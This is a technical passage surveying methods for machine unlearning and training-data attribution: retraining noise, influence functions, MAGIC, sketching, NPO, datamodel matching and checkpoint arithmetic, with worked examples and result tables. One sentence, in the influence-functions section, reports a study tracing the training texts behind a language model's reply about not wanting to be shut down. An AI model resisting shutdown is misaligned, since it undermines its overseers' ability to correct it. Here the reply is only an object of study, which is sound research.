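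The correction helps more as the total number of runs, N, grows. Vary and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2) with the correction, but only N^(−1/3) with simple averaging, even with the best choice of R. Making the bound ten times smaller takes 100 times as many runs with the correction and 1,000 times as many without it. The experiments testing the correction used 12,000 trained models for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for each of the two language tasks.

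### How many runs are enough

Suppose an experimenter trains n models on D and n on D∖S, and compares their average outputs. The experimenter wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the forget set has no effect and detects a real effect 80% of the time. Let d be the shift caused by the forget set, divided by the standard deviation of the retraining noise. If the noise is roughly normal and equally large on both sides, the number of runs per side is

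n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%.

| Shift, as a multiple of the noise | Runs per side |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 63 |
| 1/4 | 251 |
| 1/10 | 1,570 |

Very small experiments need a few more runs than this, because the experimenter must also estimate the size of the noise. In the toy model, removing the 6 shifts the output by 1.33 times the noise, and detecting that shift takes about nine runs per side.

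The CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough estimate of how hard it would be to detect the removal of one image. Suppose the effects of individual images on an output add up, and positive and negative effects roughly balance. With 50,000 images, a typical image then shifts the output by about 2/√50,000, or 0.9%, of the standard deviation between random halves of the data. At λ = 3.43, this shift is about 0.5% of the retraining noise, and detecting it would take roughly 670,000 training runs with the image and as many without it. Images that a model memorizes have much larger effects on the model's outputs for those same images, which explains how Feldman and Zhang could find them with a few thousand runs.

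Too few runs can also make an unlearning method look successful. If the original and retrained models differ by a quarter of the noise, a test with five runs per side detects the difference only about 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate, so a developer who left the original model unchanged would usually pass. To show a match, the developer should decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable and train enough models to rule out a larger one.

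Training the models with and without the forget set from the same seed can reduce the number of runs needed. If the seed shifts both outputs in the same direction, part of the noise cancels when the experimenter subtracts one output from the other. A correlation of 0.5 between the paired outputs halves the number of runs. But deleting data can change the order of all later training examples, so the experimenter has to measure the correlation.

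### Variation between pretraining runs

There is less evidence on pretraining because each run is so expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest set of repeated runs. It adds nine runs with new seeds for each of the five smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 410 million parameters, making 50 runs with the originals.

Average scores on multiple-choice tests were similar across seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose training loss spiked suddenly. The seeds agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, this means two models trained on the same data choose the same option about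 62% of the time. A developer checking whether a modified model answers each question as one retrained model does should therefore expect many mismatches unrelated to the forget set. These models were small, and larger ones that get most questions right would presumably agree more often.

Larger models can also be noisy. A 2025 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series reports on 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight seeds on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting weights changed. It was relatively stable on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible continuations of a text. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports standard deviations on a group of tests of about 0.4 to 0.6 points for two sets of 1.3-billion-parameter models, and less than 0.1 for two sets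 of 3.3-billion-parameter models. Each figure comes from only three seeds, so the true values could easily be several times larger.

Fixing one source of randomness removes little of the noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources had added independent noise, the standard deviation with both varying would have been 0.0105. Apparently either change alone is enough to make training diverge from the original run. Someone who wants to repeat "the same run without the file" would therefore preserve very little of the original run by keeping the starting weights but reshuffling the data.

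Whether this variation matters depends on the size of the change in the data. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on each resulting dataset. The difference between the average benchmark scores was 3.3 times the noise, and every run on one dataset beat every run on the other. By the formula above, two runs per dataset would have been enough, but replacing an entire training corpus is a far larger change than deleting a book.

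*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a first stage of training on artificial data helps language models, comparing models with and without that stage for each of three seeds. HellaSwag scores rose by a large margin with every seed. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experiment with one seed could have shown either a benefit or a harm.

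The error bars usually reported with benchmark scores reflect only the limited number of test questions, so they don't include variation between training runs. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), that variation was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar.

### When only one run is affordable

A developer with a single large model can still estimate some of the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a benchmark score moves between a training run's last few checkpoints. This requires no extra training and shows whether the score depends on exactly when training stopped. But it may greatly understate the variation in individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues found that each model settled on its final answers late in training, while its agreement with models trained from other seeds stayed at about 0.5.

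The developer can get a better estimate from smaller models by training ten with the forget set and ten without it, then measuring both the shift and the noise. If the noise is similar at full size, one large model trained with the forget set and one trained without it must differ by about 2.8 times the noise for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The developer needs to check that the noise is similar at two or more sizes, because spikes like those in the 410-million-parameter runs may not appear in smaller models.

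With some planning, one training run can hold many experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 210 billion tokens and built ten experiments into its data, changing 1.8% of the tokens. In one experiment, they inserted benchmark questions with their answers. Inserting questions four times raised the model's score on them by about one point, and inserting them 144 times raised it by 19. The combined run also reproduced results from five earlier papers, each of which had used separate training runs.

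The experiments could interfere with one another, for instance if the model learned something from text planted for one experiment that affected the results of another. To check for this before the main run, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training an existing model on the data for different experiments and looked for changes in the results of the others. They found only negligible interactions.

A developer could use this design to prepare for deletion requests. The developer would invent several hundred insurance claims and train the model on a random half. The difference in how well the model predicts details from the two halves would show the average effect of training on a claim of that kind in that run, and the held-out half would show how well the model predicts those details without training on the claim. This wouldn't show what the model would have output about one real claimant's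 settlement if that claimant's file had been left out.

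## Influence functions: predicting the reference without retraining

An influence function estimates what a model would have output if one claimant's file had been left out of training, using only the trained model and its data. It calculates how the output would change if the file had slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates to zero weight. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

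### Down-weighting one example

Let θ be the model's weights and ℓ_i(θ) the loss on example i, which is higher when the model fits that example worse. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over N examples, J(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ_i(θ).

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, start by subtracting a little of one example's loss. For an example z, they minimize

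J(θ) − t · ℓ_z(θ).

At t = 0 this is ordinary training. At t = 1/N the loss on z no longer contributes to the average, so the minimum is the one for the dataset without z.

The derivation uses the gradient ∇ℓ_z, which lists how fast the loss on z rises as each weight increases. It also uses the Hessian H, the table of second derivatives of the average loss J. These show how fast each slope of J changes as each weight changes, and so how sharply J curves.

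1. Let θ(t) be the weights that minimize the expression above. Every slope is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(t)) = t · ∇ℓ_z(θ(t)).
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to t, at t = 0. This gives H · θ′(0) = ∇ℓ_z(θ(0)).
3. Solve for the rate of change: θ′(0) = H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_z(θ(0)).
4. Follow that rate in a straight line to t = 1/N: θ(1/N) ≈ θ(0) + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ_z(θ(0)).

Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of an output predicts the change in that output.

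The toy model outputs 10, the mean of 4, 6, 8 and 22, because this value of θ minimizes the average of ½(θ − x)². At θ = 10, the gradient for the 22 is 10 − 22 = −12, and the Hessian is 1. The predicted change from removing the 22 is therefore −12/4 = −3, which gives a predicted output of 7, while the true output without the 22 is 6.

The prediction falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, and the 22 supplies a quarter of that curvature. The exact path is θ(t) = 10 − 12t/(1 − t), which reaches 6 at t = 1/4, while the straight line reaches only 7. For a mean of N numbers, the predicted change is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is 75% for four numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. The prediction improves as N grows because each number supplies less of the curvature and the extrapolation is shorter.

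### Why neural networks break the derivation

The derivation assumes that the average loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. This holds for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where Bae and colleagues found that influence functions closely match retraining. A neural network usually has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The loss may also be flat or curve downward in some directions, and then H has no usable inverse.

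Practitioners replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never curves downward. They also add a small positive number, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The formula then gives an answer for any network, but that answer can be far from the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues divide the difference into five parts:

- Warm start. Retraining from scratch begins at the initial weights, while the derivation begins at the trained ones. If there are many minima, the two can end in different places.
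- Proximity. Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. In the toy model, a damping of 1 would double the curvature and halve the predicted change, from −3 to −1.5.
- Non-convergence. Suppose training stopped when the toy model's output was 9. Continuing without the 22 would take it to 6, a drop of 3. But finishing the original training would have raised it by 1, so the deletion accounts for a drop of 4. Influence functions try to leave out the effect of the extra training.
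- Linearization. This is the error from following a straight line instead of the true path, which gave 7 instead of 6.
- Solver error. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10^18 entries, so nobody inverts it exactly.

Bae and colleagues call the first three parts "gaps" because they come from asking a different question, and call only the last two "errors". For each network, they deleted one random training example at a time, 20 times, and measured how each of the five parts changed the outputs. The three gaps dominated in every neural network they tested, from small regression models to image classifiers and a two-layer language model.

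### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues then define the target that influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θ_s be the trained weights, whether or not training had converged. The PBRF gives the weights that minimize

(1/N) · Σ D_i(θ, θ_s) − (1/N) · ℓ_z(θ) + (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ_s‖².

Here D_i, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on example i has moved from the trained model's prediction, and γ is the damping. The first term keeps the predictions close to where they were, the second makes the model fit z worse, and the third keeps the weights close to θ_s. Without the second term, θ_s would minimize the objective, so the definition doesn't require the original training to have reached a minimum.

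Influence functions therefore estimate how a trained model would change if it were made to fit z worse while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. The table shows how well they predicted the change in test loss after removing one training image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each number is the correlation between the prediction and one of three targets.

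| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship, so the first two columns show little consistent agreement.

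Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. It could help an investigator find the records that push the insurance model toward stating a settlement figure. But retrain equivalence depends on what a model trained without the file would do, and the PBRF starts from a model trained on it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead attribute the poor match with retraining to noise, writing that leave-one-out retraining "is not broken, just noisy". As with the linear datamodeling score, this noise lowers the correlation even for a perfect prediction. This is a fair objection to the first column, since Bae and colleagues retrained only once per deletion, and reusing the starting weights removes little of the noise if the data order changes. On small tasks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common influence methods could approximate the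 distribution after one deletion well. Noise may therefore explain much of the disagreement, but the gaps remain, and separating their effects from noise in a large model would take many retrainings.

### Influence functions on language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended the method from models with about 300 million parameters to language models with up to 52 billion. It approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have 10^12 entries, while the two small ones have about a million each. It also did the compute-intensive calculation once per model output and reused the result for every training example.

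For a reply about not wanting to be shut down, the most influential texts in the largest model had similar themes, such as a struggle to survive, while those in an 810-million-parameter model mostly shared words with the reply. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF but left open how well the PBRF describes training. They expected the method to miss large reorganizations of what a model has learned. They studied only pretraining and searched only part of the training data.

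Later tests on language models have had mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data. Yu, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. One task taught the model new functions that always return the same value.

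With one document per fact, EK-FAC found the right document 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of its 50 highest-ranked documents were right. TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Keyword search did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Its gradient for a word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once a model has learned a fact and gives the key word a probability of 99%, this factor shrinks the word's gradient to 1% of the size it would otherwise have. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, removing the factor improved predictions of what happens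 after retraining by up to 4.9 times.

But finding the documents that teach a fact is different from predicting a reference model. When 50 documents teach the same fact, an accurate estimate of any one document's influence should be close to zero, because the other 49 still teach it.

### Differentiating through training

In unrolled differentiation, a developer differentiates the training run itself, and so doesn't have to assume that training reached a minimum. Each training example gets a weight, normally 1, that scales its effect on every step. The developer then uses the chain rule to compute how the final output depends on that weight.

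Suppose the toy model starts at 0 and takes two steps, and each step adds one eighth of every number's distance from the current output. The output moves from 0 to 5, then to 7.5. In the first step, the 22 adds 22/8 = 2.75. Half of this remains after the second step, because that step halves the output's distance from the mean. The 22 also adds (22 − 5)/8 = 2.125 in the second step. The derivative is 1.375 + 2.125 = 3.5, so the predicted output without the 22 is 7.5 − 3.5 = 4. Running both steps with the 22 at zero weight gives 3.66.

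With more steps, the derivative approaches 3, the value the influence function gave. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. If the step sizes shrink suitably and training settles quickly enough into a minimum, unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function, apart from movement along directions in which the loss is flat. Because this result allows the loss to have many minima, it justifies influence functions under weaker assumptions than the textbook derivation does. In a small regression experiment, predictions from the two methods correlated at about 0.9 late in training.

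### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom, in *MAGIC*, calculate this derivative exactly for much larger models. They first divide the error of any prediction into two parts. Let f be the output of a retrained model and f̂ the prediction. Averaged over seeds,

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

The first part is reducible, because a better prediction would lower it. The second is the variance of the retraining noise, which no method can predict from the data. In the toy model, an influence function predicts that removing the 6 gives 11, while the retrained average is 11.33. The reducible error is 0.11 and the irreducible error is 1, so a perfect method would eliminate only a tenth of the total error.

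MAGIC removes the second part by fixing the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice. It predicts what that one run would have produced if some training examples had been given zero weight. Averaging these predictions over several seeds would also estimate the behavior of new runs.

The calculation works backward from one output through every training step, adding up each example's contribution, so a single pass gives the influence of every training example on that output. The pass needs the model's state at each step. Storing all the states would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves a few and recomputes the rest.

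The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights barely change the derivative. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom say that essentially no known attribution method can work well for them. Developers can often alter a routine to make it smooth, but the reference model must then come from the altered routine too. They can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the model's starting parameters, but the estimate then leaves out the effect of the data used in those steps.

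Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the results with the predictions using a rank correlation called the linear datamodeling score. MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, while the best existing methods scored about 0.25. For a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

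The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which are designed to predict the average over seeds instead of the result of one run. MAGIC's scores are still strong evidence that the effect of a small random deletion on a fixed run is predictable. They don't show that the same holds for pretraining a large language model, because the Gemma experiment covered only fine-tuning.

### Many outputs at once

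MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each output, and each pass takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single output on CIFAR-10, that means 15 minutes on one GPU. TRAK and EK-FAC take much longer for one output, but their total compute stays roughly the same however many outputs there are. Using MAGIC for a thousand questions to the insurance model would take as much compute as training the model 3,000 to 5,000 times.

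In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by measuring combinations of outputs. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can give the influence of each training example on any weighted sum of outputs. They choose a limited number of sums, run a backward pass and a paired forward pass for each, and use the results to estimate the influences on each output. The table shows scores for 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data, with CIFAR-10 in the second column and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories in the third.

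| Backward passes | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

These scores are higher than those of every other practical method that Chen and colleagues tried with the same number of passes. But using a tenth of the passes lowers the score by about 60%, so using fewer passes is better suited to a rough search for influential data than to checking whether one output matches the reference.

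*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a more general method. After one long precomputation, it could predict any of the model's outputs with any small set of training examples deleted. It also adds higher-order terms to the linear approximation. In the toy model, the exact change −12t/(1 − t) equals −12(t + t² + t³ + …). At t = 1/4, the first term gives a predicted output of 7, the first two give 6.25, and the first three give 6.06, while the exact output is 6.

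For a real model, the second-order terms alone would need an entry for every pair of training examples, so Gunn stores a sketch, which is a small random summary. The method repeats the training calculation many times, each time changing the examples' weights in a random direction and recording how the result varies to several orders. The number of repetitions grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 times as much computation as the original training, and an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 times as much.

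The proof assumes stability, meaning that the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Gunn checked this assumption in minimal experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model. The result suggests that accurate predictions without retraining are possible in principle, but precomputation equivalent to 100 training runs is far too much for a large model.

### Predicting a whole distribution

A specification that refers to A(D∖S) as a distribution needs more than its average. Suppose the insurance model's estimate for a certain claim averages $8,000 across seeds, whether or not the training data include one file. Nearly every run with the file gives an estimate close to $8,000, while the estimates from runs without it range from $2,000 to $14,000. The file has no influence on the average, but the two distributions are still very different under the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning.

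Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define distributional influence, which can measure the change in the mean, the change in the variance or the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

They demonstrate the difference by fitting curves to a small set of points. Removing the point x₃₀ shifts the mean prediction at a test location more than removing any other point. Removing x₃₁ shifts the mean only modestly but makes the predictions vary much more between runs. By Wasserstein distance, x₃₁ has the largest influence, and a method that measures only changes in the mean could miss it.

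To predict the new distribution, they train several models on all the data and estimate how the deletion would change each model's output. Adding these changes to the original outputs approximates a sample of outputs from retrained models. In the toy model, the deletion would shift every run by the same amount and change only the mean, but neural network runs can shift by different amounts, so the spread can change too. With handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variance with little effect on the mean, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

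This approach gives information that a single influence score can't, but it needs several trained models, and the experiments were small. Someone with only one trained model can estimate how that model would respond, but not how the spread would change.

### Scores that change with the seed

Influence scores can vary between training runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits in two data orders that differed only in the positions of two images of the digit 1. Existing methods gave one image a high score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later. Each score could be right about its own run, because the image may have mattered more when it came early. But such scores are unreliable for deciding whether to delete the image before training a new model.

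Panda and colleagues define the influence of S by imagining many models trained with S and many trained without it, and asking how easily an observer could tell from an output which group a model belongs to. If the outputs are normally distributed, the score μ is the shift S causes divided by the retraining noise, the same ratio that determines how many runs an experiment needs. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

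Summarizing an example's influence as a single number can hide differences that matter to a developer. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by one point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but a developer who will retrain only once might prefer the certain gain, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second example. Panda and colleagues argue that because training consists of so many small steps, the comparison approaches the normal case, in which μ is enough to rank examples.

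Training hundreds of models would take too much compute, so f-INE estimates μ from one run. At many points during training, it measures how closely the gradient for a test question aligns with the gradients of two batches, one that includes S and one that doesn't. These two sets of measurements replace the two groups of models.

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions mixed with a few that expressed biased opinions. For one topic, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for an existing method called LESS. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three random seeds, relative to their average size.

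But consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate predictions of retraining. Both sets of measurements come from a model that trains on S throughout the run. The estimate may work well for finding poisoned data, as it did here, but not for predicting how a model trained without those data would behave.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on which reference the specification names. The costs in the table are approximate.

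| What someone wants to know | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples push the trained model toward an output? | Influence functions, with a keyword search as a check | Gradients for the training data searched |
| What would this run have output without a few examples? | MAGIC | Three to five trainings per output |
| What would new runs output on average? | MAGIC averaged over seeds, or influence functions if tests against retraining support them | Several trained models |
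| How much would new runs vary? | Distributional influence | Several trained models |
| Which examples have effects that stand out from the noise? | f-INE for a first ranking, then retraining | One run, plus the retraining |

Developers must also plan for MAGIC before training. They need to use a smooth training routine, and to record the seed, data order and software so that they can repeat the run exactly. Someone who has only the finished weights can't use the method.

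It is sensible to check the chosen method against a few real retrainings of a smaller model. The test deletions should resemble the planned one, because a method that predicts the effect of removing random examples may fail to predict the effect of removing a chosen forget set.

### Large removals

First-order estimates get worse as the forget set grows. When k of N numbers are removed, the predicted change in their mean is only 1 − k/N of the true change. If the forget set is the 8 and the 22, which are half of the data, the influence function predicts that the mean will fall from 10 to 7.5, but it actually falls to 5.

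The toy model is easy to correct because the missing factor is known, but neural networks have no such simple factor. Bae and colleagues found that linearization error rose sharply as they removed more data, and the warm-start gap also grew. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, full MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For the fine-tuned language model it stayed above 0.99, so the amount of data that can be removed before estimates fail depends on the training.

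Those deletions were random, whereas a forget set usually contains related examples, such as duplicate passages. If either of two copies is enough for a model to learn a passage, its output might be

1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the copies. Each copy then has an influence of zero, so a first-order estimate predicts that removing both will change nothing, when in fact the output falls from 1 to 0. Lowering both weights together doesn't help, because the output is still flat near full weight. A second-order term would capture the effect of two copies, but with ten copies only a tenth-order term would.

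Gunn raises the same concern about methods that add up separate influences, and notes that more computing power can't reduce the error in the sum. For both the publisher's request and the developer's, adding up each passage's influence could therefore greatly underestimate the effect of removing all the passages. Training small models with and without the whole forget set would likely predict the reference better.

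## Changing a trained model to match the reference

An unlearning method has to alter the trained weights, since predicting what the reference model would output doesn't change the model that people are using. Most methods for neural networks do this by training the model a little further, which takes a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

Training lowers the loss on each example, so an obvious way to undo it is to raise the loss again. Gradient ascent does this by moving the weights in the direction that most quickly increases the loss on the forget set.

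The toy model outputs 10, the mean of 4, 6, 8 and 22. Its loss on the 22 is half the squared distance between the output and 22. Suppose the forget set contains only the 22, and each ascent step increases that distance by 10%. The output moves from 10 to 8.8, then 7.48, then 6.03, which is close to the reference output of 6. But the fourth step takes it to 4.43, and the fiftieth to about −1,387. Nothing in gradient ascent makes it stop at 6, because that value depends on the three retained numbers, which it never uses.

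The right number of steps also depends on the forget set. If both the 8 and the 22 must be removed, ascent pushes the output away from their mean, 15. The reference output is then 5, and ascent comes closest to it after seven steps, at 5.26. Stopping after three steps would leave the output at 8.3.

In language models, gradient ascent has a further problem: it pushes hardest once the model has already forgotten a word. This is because the gradient for a word shrinks as the model learns it, and ascent uses the same gradient in reverse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the result "catastrophic collapse". In its experiments on TOFU, the set of questions about 200 invented authors, gradient ascent soon made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model produce gibberish. When the forget set was 1% of the authors, the model was most similar to a retrained one after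 the sixth step and then got rapidly worse.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the push weaken as the model forgets. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to a forgotten answer, and p₀ the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive setting. Each forgotten answer then contributes the same gradient as in ascent, multiplied by

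W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

W starts at 1. When p has fallen to a hundredth of p₀, W is about 0.02 if β = 1 but still 0.77 if β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes ordinary gradient ascent. For a simple classifier whose forgotten examples have little in common, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their original values grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

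Zhang and colleagues counted a method as successful on TOFU if a statistical test could not distinguish the modified model's scores on the forgotten questions from a retrained model's. When the forget set was 10% of TOFU's authors, only NPO combined with further training on retained data passed while keeping most of the model's other abilities. The retained data also improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. A retrained model behaves similarly when it fluently invents details about authors who were not in its training data.

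But NPO still pushes p toward zero, whatever probability the reference model would give. Its main advantage is that it overshoots slowly. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods at the epoch where each came closest to the retrained model, which a developer without a retrained model couldn't identify. This matters less for NPO, whose scores leveled off, than for ascent, whose best results were brief and came at a different time in each case.

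### The missing target

The loss on each forgotten example should stop changing when it reaches the reference model's loss on that example, but nobody knows what that loss is. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the "missing targets" problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*.

Sometimes the loss on the forget set should barely change. In Triantafillou and colleagues' example, gradient ascent on the two circles would be wrong from the first step, because the retrained model still recognizes them. The loss on retained examples may also need to rise, if the model had learned about them partly from similar examples in the forget set.

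A single stopping time therefore can't suit a whole forget set. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images while running SCRUB, Kurmanji and colleagues' method, on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The classifier's outputs came closest to the retrained models' outputs at different times for different images, and for many images they then moved past them. Stopping late enough to avoid under-forgetting some images therefore pushed others too far.

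### Training toward predicted outputs

Georgiev and colleagues first considered what a developer could do with the reference model's outputs but not its weights. In their procedure, oracle matching ("oracle" is their word for the reference model), the developer trains the original model to reproduce the reference model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Because every example has its own target, training for too long does little harm.

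A test of oracle matching on small image classifiers compared 100 modified models with 100 retrained ones, image by image. Oracle matching came close to the retrained models with less than 5% of the compute of full retraining. Training from scratch needed more than 60% of the full retraining compute to do as well on the forget set. A sample of about 4% of the data was enough for the match to extend to most retained images outside the sample.

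An experiment with a linear model shows why matching the reference has to include the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues fitted 400 weights to 100 examples and then removed five. Less than 0.01% of the required change in the weights lay in directions that the retained examples cover. Matching the reference on retained examples alone therefore made almost no progress, even with perfect targets. Combining gradient descent on the retained examples with gradient ascent on the forgotten ones moved the weights quickly toward the reference at first, but then they diverged.

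Anyone with the reference model's outputs probably has the reference model too, so a practical method has to predict them. Datamodel matching does this in three steps:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data. For each input x to be matched, fit a linear datamodel, which gives every training example i a coefficient β_i(x) for its effect on the output.
2. Predict the reference output by subtracting the forgotten examples' coefficients from the original output: h(x) = f(x) − Σ β_i(x), where the sum runs over the forget set.
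3. Train the original model to output h(x) on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 3.0 for its correct class, and two similar photographs in the forget set have coefficients of 0.8 and 0.5. The target score is then 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.7. For a photograph unrelated to the forget set, the coefficients add up to about zero, so the target is about the same as the original score.

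Datamodels can handle some duplicates that influence functions can't, such as a passage that a model can learn from either of two copies. If each random subset contains half the data, a subset with one copy lacks the other about half the time, so each copy gets a coefficient of 0.5. Subtracting both coefficients correctly predicts that the model's output falls from 1 to 0 when both copies are removed. If only one copy is removed, the method predicts a fall to 0.5, but the output stays at 1. With ten copies, each coefficient is only about 0.002, so the method predicts almost no change from removing them all.

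In the image experiments, datamodel matching came close to full retraining and did better than earlier methods given the same compute. Several of those methods left the model further from the reference than it had started. Datamodel matching was least accurate on a minority of retained images, possibly because the extra training reversed some of the original model's overfitting to them.

These comparisons leave out the compute used to build the datamodels, for which Georgiev and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models. They treat this as one-time compute to be spread over many requests. Even with 1,000 models, a developer would need roughly 1,000 requests before the method took less compute than retraining each time, and the datamodels may become inaccurate as repeated changes move the model away from the original. Replacing them with TRAK, an influence method that took about a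 thousandth of the compute, gave worse matches, though still better than those of the earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues tested only classifiers with few classes. Applying the method to a language model would mean predicting a score for every word in its vocabulary.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers usually save checkpoints during training, and a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set is unaffected by that data. The developer can't deploy that checkpoint as a replacement, because it also lacks everything the model learned afterward. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi et al., 2025) uses it to estimate how the forget set changed the model.

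Their method, model state arithmetic (MSA), trains the old checkpoint on the forget set and records how each weight changes. It then subtracts a multiple of that change from the final model:

θ_new = θ_final − α · (θ₁ − θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the checkpoint, θ₁ is the checkpoint after training on the forget set, and α sets the size of the correction. If training the checkpoint raises a weight from 0.30 to 0.34 and α is 1, the method lowers that weight in the final model by 0.04. A developer can also train the checkpoint on an equally small sample of retained data and add a multiple of the resulting change, which helps preserve other abilities.

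An older technique, task vectors, measures the change by training the final model on the forget set again. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this estimates the change poorly because the final model has already learned the data.

They tested both on OLMo-2-7B, an open language model with published checkpoints. They fine-tuned it on data about all the TOFU authors, then tried to remove what it had learned about 10% of them. For each question, another language model judged whether the modified model's answer was closest to the true answer, a wrong answer from the dataset, or the answer of a model retrained without those authors. The table gives the percentage of questions with each verdict. RMU is a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on the forget set.

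| Method | Forgotten authors: answer not closest to the truth | Forgotten authors: answer closest to the retrained model's | Other authors: knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 19 | 14 | 94 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before TOFU | 84 | 42 | 82 |
| MSA, checkpoint 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 78 | 31 | 64 |
| Task vectors | 53 | 26 | 82 |
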